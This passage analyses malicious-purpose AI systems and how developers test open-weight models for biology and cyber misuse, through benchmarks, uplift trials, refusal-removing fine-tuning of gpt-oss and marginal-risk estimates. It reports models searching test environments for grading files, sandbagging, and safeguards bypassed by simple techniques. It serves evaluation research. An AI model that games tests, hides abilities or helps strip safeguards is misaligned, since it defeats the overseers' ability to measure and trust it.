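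There is little evidence about how people used the model. They downloaded it over 1,400 times before Hugging Face disabled access. Kurenkov says the downloaders were clearly not academics intent on research, but nobody seems to have asked them, and many were probably curious viewers. Fortune (2022) reported that Kilcher demanded "an actual, concrete instance" of harm. Kurenkov compares this to releasing a malware toolkit and saying a few days later that it must be fine because nobody has shown any harm. He is right that a few days without documented harm is very weak evidence that a release is safe.

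The verdict depends on whether one is judging the bots or the weights. The bots were a system for posting hate speech to people who had not agreed to take part in an experiment, which fits the definition of a malicious-purpose system even though Kilcher called it a prank. The weights are harder to classify. They would have been a research tool if only a few research groups had received them, but offering them to the whole audience of a video about the "worst AI ever" did not fit a research purpose.

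Hundreds of researchers later signed a statement condemning the "deployment" of GPT-4chan. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* replied that a letter against one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". That defence of Kilcher may be fair, but it doesn't make the release any more suitable for research.

### An uncensored model published for research

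Suppose a university group trains the refusals out of an open-weight model and publishes the result. Deliberately removing a safeguard looks bad, but the group may have a good reason. For example, testing whether a safety classifier catches harmful answers requires a model that will give them.

If a group has removed a model's refusals, the first thing to check is whether it did anything else to the model. Removing refusals lets people use abilities the model already had, while training it on phishing templates, as WormGPT's creator claimed to have done, adds skill at a crime. A group that only removed refusals has a much better claim to be doing research.

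Another sign of a system's purpose is who can get the model. A group that wants to compare results with 20 other laboratories can send them the weights privately, while a public download better fits the purpose of letting anyone check a published finding. Advertising the model on a criminal forum would fit neither purpose. The share of use that is harmful doesn't help much here, because nobody can measure it.

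A system that was neither trained to cause harm nor marketed for crime is not a malicious-purpose system. Publishing it could still be wrong, depending on what it can do and what help people can already get elsewhere.

### A penetration-testing agent

In a penetration test, specialists attack an organisation's computers at its request and report how they got in. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that carries out such attacks by itself.

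The closest precedent is Metasploit, a toolkit on GitHub that packages known attacks so people can easily reuse them. It includes EternalBlue, a set of attacks on Windows that reportedly leaked from the US National Security Agency and later drove the WannaCry ransomware outbreak. Criminals could use Metasploit to break into computers, but security professionals commonly use it to check whether their systems are vulnerable.

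The training and objective of an agent that breaks into computers reveal almost nothing about its purpose, because security testers and criminal hackers need the same skills. The difference is that testers have permission. Hugging Face's rules in 2023 restricted code designed to "gain unauthorized access" to a computer. This is the right distinction, but someone who inspects the agent's code can't tell whether its future targets will have agreed.

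The features around the attack are better evidence of a system's purpose than the attack itself. A legitimate product might require customers to prove that they control the target, keep a record that the client can read, and stop once it has shown a way in. The ability to hide from security software is ambiguous, since some clients want to know whether their defenders would notice an intruder. A function that encrypts the client's files and demands payment in cryptocurrency is much less ambiguous. The judgment also depends on whether the seller checks its customers at all.

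Some criminals will probably use even a carefully designed agent, just as some use WhiteRabbitNeo. Criminal use alone doesn't give a product a malicious purpose, although it may be a reason to restrict who can buy it.

### Do tools have purposes?

When Hugging Face removed GPT-4chan, one user objected that "a model is a tool". Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, an essay on the Urbina experiment, expresses a similar view in its title. On this view, only people have purposes, so we should judge only what they do with a tool. For example, one person could use GPT-4chan's weights to harass strangers, while another could use them to train a filter that blocks harassment.

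People who hold this view can also point to cases where others have misjudged a tool. In 2020, the American recording industry complained to GitHub that youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos, got around copyright protections. GitHub removed the program, but restored it after a public outcry and, apparently, legal advice that the complaint was wrong. It then set up a $1 million fund to help developers fight similar claims.

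The opposing view is that design and marketing make some tools harmful in nearly every use. A woman could use DeepNude on her own photograph, but hardly anyone wanted it for that. Judging a tool only by its use means waiting for victims to come forward, and many never find out what someone did with their picture.

Defenders of the first view can reply that this complaint is about people. DeepNude's design matters because it is evidence of what its maker wanted. Condemning the technology itself would be a mistake, since the same method has innocent uses. It would also achieve little, because other people rebuilt DeepNude after its creator withdrew it.

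Tools have no purposes of their own, but one can still judge a system by its design and marketing as well as its use, because people build and advertise products for a purpose. A person who sells a nudification app, for example, has acted on a purpose before any customer uploads a photograph.

People still disagree about how to treat makers who intend no harm but could foresee it. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that governments should regulate AI by its intended use and foreseeable effects, as the law of war does with weapons. The EU's AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to anticipate "reasonably foreseeable misuse", as Teichmann explains in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*. Foreseeability is a good reason to demand precautions from a maker, but it is a poor test of malicious purpose because every capable general-purpose model has foreseeable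 misuses.

### Two errors

One error is to condemn a legitimate research tool because it looks dangerous. In 2021, GitHub removed code that demonstrated how to exploit four flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email system. Security researchers normally publish such code once a fix is available, and hacking groups were already using these flaws widely, so the removal probably hindered defenders more than attackers. It also looked self-interested, since Microsoft owns GitHub. After protests, GitHub adopted a narrower rule aimed at attackers who use its servers to deliver malware in active attacks.

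The other error is to clear a harmful product because it has a disclaimer. A nudification site can ask each customer to tick a box confirming that the person in the photograph has agreed. Adding the box costs the site nothing, and the site doesn't check whether the answer is true. A site that really served consenting adults could require customers to prove they are the person in the picture, but it would probably lose most of its sales.

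Wrongly removing a legitimate tool is easier to correct than leaving a harmful one up. GitHub put youtube-dl back online within weeks, but a woman whose fake nudes have spread through her school or workplace can't get every copy deleted. This is a reason to act more readily against products like DeepNude than against tools like Metasploit, whose wrongful removal would also leave defenders worse off.

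## Testing what a general model could do in the wrong hands

Because a general-purpose model has no malicious purpose to look for, developers try to find out before release what it could do for a malicious user. They test it on the kind of help such a user would want.

To test a model, a developer first names a harmful outcome and the kind of person who might cause it. The person matters because a model that is useless to an expert may be a great help to a beginner. Under OpenAI's policy on severe risks, for example, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, to create known biological threats. In cybersecurity, OpenAI worries more about skilled attackers who could use a model to work on a much larger scale.

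The developer then works out which steps that person can't manage now. A novice can download a paper about a virus, for instance, but probably can't tell why an experiment failed. The developer tests the model on these steps, usually through harmless stand-ins such as finding a mistake in an ordinary laboratory protocol.

The last step is to compare the results with what people achieve without the model, using the other means available to them. The difference is the model's uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the term also covers beneficial gains. Uplift on a harmless stand-in task often helps biologists doing legitimate work.

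### Question benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and the simplest kind is a list of questions. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, has specialists write and review several benchmarks of this kind. In most of them, each question lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. With ten statements, a random guess succeeds about once in a thousand tries.

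Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with 12 other open-weight models on four of SecureBio's benchmarks.

| Subject of the questions | Expert reference score | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| Advanced research problems, with written answers | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |
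| Virology methods and troubleshooting | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% |

All 13 models beat the expert reference on the pathogen questions, and the weakest scored 48.3%. Hosted models had passed experts well before that. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

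Low scores on these benchmarks are more informative than high ones. A model that can't spot a fault in a written protocol is unlikely to help a novice fix a failed experiment. Even one that can might not help much, because the novice has to describe the problem properly, understand the answer and carry it out by hand.

### Agent tasks

Agent tasks give the model software tools and a longer piece of work. Reflection AI used ten DNA-design problems from SecureBio and allowed up to two and a half hours for each attempt. Biologists routinely do this work, but it could also help someone prepare genetic material from a dangerous pathogen. A program checked the designs, and Beam passed 23 of the 28 attempts it completed. Three other models passed every time. Nobody made the DNA, so it is unknown whether the designs would have worked in a laboratory.

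Cybersecurity is easier to simulate, since a practice network is made of the same software as a real one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, its open-weight model. The first is a set of "capture the flag" puzzles, where the model has to break into a deliberately weak program to find a hidden string of text. The second is the cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to navigate, combining several steps into a complete attack.

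OpenAI tested models on five cyber ranges, four of them easy. Without hints, every model scored 0%, including o3. On the puzzles, gpt-oss failed mostly for reasons that had little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands and abandoning promising approaches too soon.

This was weak reassurance even at the time, because developers were working hard to fix those general faults for ordinary customers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, says that in 2025 models began completing expert-level cyber tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance. A cyber result from 2025 is therefore very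 weak evidence of what a model released now could do.

The number of attempts also matters. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for someone searching open-source code on their own computer, but an intruder who fails hundreds of times on a live network will probably attract attention.

### Uplift trials with novices

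An uplift trial measures what people do with a model, while the other tests give only indirect evidence of this. Researchers assign participants, ideally at random, to work with or without AI, then compare the results.

The largest public trial in a real laboratory ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and one group could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, and used a type of virus that gene therapies rely on. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that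 included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with internet access but no AI (6.6%). The trial found no uplift, but nine successes are too few to rule it out. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate, so the trial could have missed a doubling.

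Other results from the trial suggest AI helped a little. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

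Trials of computer work have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert comparison. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI and colleagues. The models kept their normal safeguards, but 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information.

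The British institute found a similar effect on written plans. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus.

Part of the gap between these results and the laboratory trial must come from manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply. Both groups in Hong's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because it shows people's hands. But the models were also at fault, often giving participants wrong DNA sequences and recommending the wrong materials in the molecular-cloning task. Later models may not make these mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that current leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. The finding of little uplift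 therefore applies to the models of mid-2025 and may not hold for those of late 2026.

Small trials can influence release decisions too. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a trial in which Anthropic measured a 2.53-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4 and a 1.70-fold uplift for the smaller Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues say results like this contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Opus 4 stricter safeguards. They also criticize earlier trials for having as few as eight to ten participants.

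Reflection AI's trial of Beam shows the limits of a small sample. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for recreating a historical pandemic flu virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model from China. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's points. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't really support this, because it had no group working without AI, and five hours may have been too short for any difference to appear. It is better evidence that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3, though even that comparison depends heavily on one person's score.

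### The viral-shell test

Most uplift trials use novices, but a model might also help people who already have a laboratory and know how to use it. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, a hosted model it launched in 2026 for a limited group of partners, with such people in mind.

The test concerned adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. A therapy developer may want to change the virus's outer shell, but many changes stop the shell from assembling. Mythos 5 had to predict how particular genetic changes would affect assembly. The company Dyno Therapeutics supplied the candidate changes and had not published them, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

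Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos 5 for this task, but the model outperformed protein language models, which are AI systems built to work with proteins. Good predictions help gene-therapy researchers avoid making shells that fall apart. Anthropic warns that the same ability "could enable the design of dangerous viruses" in the wrong hands.

Researchers can't separate the good use from the bad one by rewriting this test, since both depend on the same prediction. Shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and predicting it falls far short of designing a dangerous virus. Anthropic still decided that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions might no longer be enough, so in Fable 5, the public version of the model, it rerouted most biology and chemistry requests to an older model.

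### Testing without the safeguards

Anthropic could respond that way because it hosts both models. Users can train away an open-weight model's refusals, so a test of the released version can badly understate the danger.

One of OpenAI's biology tests consists of long written questions about creating biological threats, on which human experts score about 20%. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure its ability to answer. After OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing and trained it further on biology, it scored above the experts.

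The AI Security Institute makes the same point about outside auditors. It says that auditors who can only send requests and read answers can't assess risks that come from modifying the model. To assess those risks, they need full access to it.

### What OpenAI did with gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to turn it into the most dangerous model that a capable attacker could make. Wallace and colleagues call this kind of worst-case fine-tuning "malicious fine-tuning". They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, who could do a lot of further training but could not train such a model from scratch.

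The team mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

For biology, the team then trained the model to search the web while it worked on specialist questions. In early experiments, the model was weakest at finding errors in laboratory protocols, so the team had o3 insert mistakes into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles and blocked websites with published solutions so that the model could not look up the answers.

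The training raised biology scores substantially. The fine-tuned model was generally the strongest open-weight model in the comparison, which included DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all from China. It scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and one point above it on the fourth. It roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests. It remained below expert level at finding errors in protocols.

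Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browsing tool, so an attacker with far less money than the one OpenAI imagined could probably get much of it.

In cybersecurity, the fine-tuning had very little effect. The released model never refused OpenAI's cyber tests, so the fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Browsing didn't help either, and the model did not use it on 74% of the puzzles.

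According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field. OpenAI released the weights after considering this finding and a comparison with models already available.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may have missed some of what the model could do. Their training sets were fairly small, they used simple tools, and they did not retrain the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its training data. They also compared gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High". A month earlier, the company had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology, so the gap between o3 and "High" was small.

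OpenAI also asked outsiders to review the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. For example, OpenAI reran one biology test after fixing faults that had inflated the scores, and it added training data that more closely resembled that test. METR considered only changes that OpenAI could make in 14 working days, and it did not assess whether the release was wise.

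METR still objected that OpenAI had not published what result would make a model "High". OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance but did not share them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close gpt-oss came to failing, which weakens the exercise. Other companies are vague as well. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the safety policies of 12 developers, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

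### Whether later developers have followed

Thinking Machines later ran a test similar to OpenAI's before releasing Inkling in July 2026 under a licence that lets anyone modify the model. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that the company fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons and cyberattacks. The company found no new uplift and judged these versions comparable to existing open-weight models. The card describes removing refusals but not training the model to be better at biology or hacking, so the test was milder than OpenAI's.

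Reflection AI seems to have done less, at least in biology and chemistry, where it reports how the safety-trained Beam performed but describes no worst-case fine-tuning. It reports that Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, the second-best rate among the 13 models, but that figure applies only to the unaltered model.

There is less evidence about Chinese developers. Petropoulos and colleagues say that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. It is unclear from this whether the two companies ran tests privately, or what Chinese companies have done for their 2026 models.

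Other people can test a model once its weights are released, but by then it is too late to withhold them. Reflection AI's comparison included eight Chinese models, none of which refused more than 35.9% of the high-risk biology requests. An ordinary test of these models probably comes closer to the worst case than it would for gpt-oss, because refusals hide less of what they can do. Such a test still doesn't show what further training in biology would add.

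### How tests go wrong

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, and testers often do it badly. The usual sign is a score that jumps when they change something minor. In a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, Beam averaged 27.9%, but 51.6% when Reflection AI counted only the best of three attempts at each problem. The second figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can retry. A stray dollar sign in the instructions could also have distorted the scores, because some models copied it into their answers and the scoring software would have counted those answers as missing if Reflection AI had not noticed.

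People can be poor at elicitation too. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using models, so the novices were not getting the models' full capability. An uplift trial with inexperienced users may therefore underestimate what experienced users could do, and people are getting more practice.

A saturated benchmark is too easy to tell models apart. Scores bunch together above the level of human experts, as they did on the pathogen questions, where one percentage point separated the top five models. The developer also loses its best argument that a model is safe, which is that it failed the test. OpenAI was close to this point by 2025. METR notes that o3 had outperformed experts on three of four biology tests, so the safety argument depended heavily on the fourth. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because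 their tests could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, or look for a way to cheat. Both Beam and Inkling searched their test environments for files that might contain grading rules or answers. They found nothing useful, but the records of their actions showed the searches. Models also sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably in a test. Reflection AI found that Beam made such remarks about as often in safety tests, excluding jailbreak tests, as in response to ordinary users' prompts.

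That is mildly reassuring, although a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, as Reflection AI acknowledges. The worst case is sandbagging, when a model deliberately answers wrongly to hide an ability. A model may be sandbagging if it does much worse on dangerous subjects than on harmless ones of similar difficulty, but developers sometimes cause the same pattern on purpose by filtering the training data. Fine-tuning that rewards correct answers probably makes sandbagging harder, which is another reason to do it even for hosted models.

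Finally, many tests stop before the difficult part of the real task, and nobody tries to use the output. A program approved Beam's DNA designs and an expert graded the flu plans with a scoring sheet, but no laboratory tried either. The gap between test scores and practical results can be large. In Hong's trial, about 95% of participants failed to finish, even though they had models that beat experts on written tests. This gap may shrink without anyone noticing, because a laboratory trial takes months and developers release new models faster than that. Reflection AI says it has started laboratory trials for its more capable models.

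## Estimating what a release adds to existing risk

Developers try to estimate a release's marginal risk, or the harm it adds. This depends on what criminals can already use, as well as on how the model scores on tests of dangerous abilities. A high-scoring model may add little harm if criminals can already download an equally capable one, but even a modest score could matter if they have never had anything like it.

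The estimate depends heavily on the baseline, which is what a developer compares the release with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines, including human performance, the models of some earlier year, the developer's own last model and a competitor's model. The same release can look dangerous compared with what people can do without AI, but harmless compared with a competitor's model. People can even disagree about whether a model adds any capability at all, as they did over Anthropic's Fable 5.

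### A framework from early 2024

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made the idea central to the debate about open-weight models. Its 25 authors included staff of Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host such models. The paper proposes six steps for analysing one kind of misuse at a time and works through two examples.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake intimate images |
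| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the threat and the people behind it | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for a way into software | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of celebrities or people they know |
| Describe the risk without open-weight models | Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws | People used Photoshop and face-swapping, and one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images |
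| Describe the existing defences | Defenders use the same tools and pay outsiders to report flaws | Platforms can take down known images, but the software is everywhere |
| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of criminals succeeding at this with an open-weight model | Many real victims, and models fine-tuned to depict one particular person |
| Ask how easily defences could adapt | Fairly easily, since defenders can use AI too and know their own systems | With difficulty, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
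| State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and better models do not greatly favour attackers | People will go on misusing models that are already out, whatever safeguards later ones have |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open-weight models added little risk in the first example and considerable risk in the second. They also graded seven published analyses of misuse against the six steps and found six of the analyses incomplete. None of those six was enough on its own to show that open-weight models had increased the risk, though being incomplete did not make them wrong.

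The framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that it has no way to weigh added risk against added benefit, leaves out the downsides of not releasing, and covers only kinds of misuse that people have already identified.

The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, took up the same idea later in 2024. *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* organised its analysis around marginal risks and benefits, but said they were "extremely difficult" to quantify. It recommended that the government monitor the field and gather evidence that could justify action later. One of its proposed warning signs was the ability of the best closed models, because open-weight models would probably match them "within months or years".

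Of the judgments in these two documents, the one about fake images has held up well, since much of that trade runs on open image models, but the one about software flaws has not. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), could build complete software attacks by itself. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but they cite an American government assessment that also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

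The marginal risk method has spread widely, but few people apply it as carefully as the six steps require. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), British and American government bodies accept that restricting the release of weights is one of the strongest safeguards, but there is no clear procedure for deciding when to do it.

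### Putting numbers in

The framework is a list of questions. A simple formula shows how the answers combine:

added harm = number of actors × rise in each actor's yearly chance of success × harm per success × years until an equivalent model appears

In a hypothetical case, 200 criminal groups are attempting a certain kind of attack, and a new open-weight model raises each group's yearly chance of success from 1.0% to 1.5%. Across all the groups, that adds an average of one extra success a year. If each success does $50 million of damage and an equivalent model would have appeared six months later anyway, the release adds $25 million of expected harm.

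Because the formula only multiplies, doubling any input doubles the answer, so the inputs people know least about matter most in practice. The next table changes one input at a time. The ranges are invented too, except for the last, which comes from measurements by the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Input | Low value | High value | Added harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of actors | 100 | 400 | $12.5 million to $50 million |
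| Rise in yearly chance of success | 0.1 percentage points | 5 percentage points | $5 million to $250 million |
| Harm per success | $5 million | $5 billion | $2.5 million to $2.5 billion |
| Time until an equivalent model appears | 4 months | 7 months | $17 million to $29 million |

On these ranges, harm per success matters most. A successful cyberattack could steal a customer database or shut down a power grid, and it is hard to know in advance which kind of attack a model will contribute to.

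Uplift trials try to measure the next quantity, the rise in the chance of success. These measurements are still rough. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the pooled estimate was compatible with anything from AI cutting novices' success by about a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6. Applied to the 1.0% in the example, that range would put the added harm between about minus $12.5 million and plus $80 million.

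A release can also lower existing risk. If defenders use the released model to fix more flaws than attackers find with it, each attacker's chance of success falls.

The formula also assumes that the same people attempt the crime with or without the model, so it leaves out any newcomers the model might attract by making an attack easy. If 1,000 people who would never have tried each gain a 0.1% chance of success a year, they add one success a year on average, as much as all 200 experienced groups together. Most of the danger from nudification tools comes from such newcomers, since few of the tools' customers could have edited the pictures by hand.

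Finally, an average doesn't show how the harm is distributed. An expected loss of $25 million could mean a steady run of frauds or a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $25 billion disaster. A government might reasonably tolerate the frauds but not the risk of such a disaster.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

The best-measured input is the time until an equivalent model appears. When NTIA asked for views in 2024, one group put the gap between closed and open-weight models at about a year and a half, and a company put it at six months to a year. These estimates were mostly impressions from general benchmarks.

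In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI matched each open-weight model to a closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases.

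AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might solve to problems that need a decade of security experience. Models had five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of February on these tasks. The other was a set of simulated networks, including one where a model must complete 32 steps to take over a company's computers. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the previous November.

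The seven-month figure is weaker evidence because AISI has few of these networks, and a model can stall on a long task for reasons unrelated to hacking. It also describes only the best open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks but did worse on the 32-step network than a closed model that was seven months older and not a leading model even when it was new. But AISI probably underrated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. They were also cheaper to use. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek.

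Other measurements roughly agree. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, also found GLM-5.2 similar to a closed model from February. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of about 5.7 months (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*). The research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for the later GLM-5.3 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

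A model can score far below its rivals and still be only a short time behind them. This may explain a July result that seemed to point the other way. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the British and American institutes' tests of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its overall score was 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually big jumps in April, and AISI had warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them.

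They did so within months. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model performed about as well as a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, four months after the closed model, and published its weights in November, a five-month lag. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Neither model completed the hardest network. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 (Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

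### What withholding a model gains

If these measurements are right, a developer that keeps a leading model's weights private can expect to delay the spread of its hacking ability by about half a year. In the invented example, that delay is worth $17 million to $29 million, compared with $25 million to $42 million when the lag was six to ten months.

This may understate the value of waiting, because defenders can use the time, which is why AISI calls the lag a preparation time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April, and Fasano and colleagues say those partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 arrived five months later. If such work meant that the equivalent model, once it appears, raised attackers' chances by 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.5, it would save $20 million a year for as long as the repairs made a difference.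 After 15 months, that saving would match the $25 million from the delay itself. The saving depends on people installing the fixes.

The lag also depends on a few companies continuing to publish their best models. EleutherAI, a non-profit that has released several open models, told NTIA in 2024 that funding was the main obstacle to capable open models, and that this funding "can disappear at the whim of a handful of well-resourced individuals". If Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, an equivalent model might take years to appear, and each decision to withhold one would have a much larger effect.

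A company that intends to publish a model's weights can still delay their release. Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, while it tested and strengthened its controls (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). But in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the controls between 64% and 100% of the time.

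### When every step looks small

The most serious problem with marginal risk appears when many developers use it in turn. In the earlier example, 200 groups each have a 1.0% yearly chance of success, and the expected harm is $100 million a year. Six developers now release models at half-year intervals. Each model raises each group's yearly chance by half a percentage point, and each developer compares its model only with the previous one.

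Every developer correctly calculates that its release adds $25 million in expected harm. But after the sixth release, the groups' chance of success is 4.0% and the expected harm is $400 million a year, $300 million more than at the start. The six estimates add up to $150 million, while the extra harm over the three years comes to $525 million. The difference is the harm that continues after each half-year ends, which no developer counts because somebody else's model would have caused it by then anyway.

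*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines for measuring the risk a release adds. A "pre-AI" baseline is the world before modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the riskiest models already available, so it rises with every release. The paper finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that industries with long experience of safety usually judge a system against fixed criteria for acceptable risk.

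A policy that sets its checks by comparison with existing models can have a rising baseline without anyone intending it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes the strictest checks for models that exceed the best closed ones and only light checks for those well below them. As closed models improve, abilities that required an outside audit one year could require only a simplified test the next, though they would be no less dangerous.

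Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 developers with published safety policies in October 2025 considered competitors' models when judging risk. OpenAI's policy, for instance, let it relax a safeguard if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. Meta set its highest risk level for models that "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning the catastrophe would not happen without that model. Read literally, this could put two equally dangerous models released in the same week below that level, since neither would be unique.

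### The developers' reply

Developers reasonably argue that if a fraudster can get the same help from a rival's model, a stricter safeguard stops nobody and only loses the careful company customers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that fixed standards "could handicap development if other actors proceed with less stringent safeguards", but acknowledges that shifting standards can produce "risk creep".

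A release may add little risk in some cases because a rival model already offers the same capability, but Williams and colleagues show that this depends on several conditions. Criminals must know that the rival model exists and what it can do. They must be able to switch to it easily, which is doubtful when it is an open-weight model that needs expensive hardware. They must also gain nothing from using both models together. The company has to judge a competitor's model and safeguards from outside, even though developers struggle to judge their own. For example, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the company's danger threshold.

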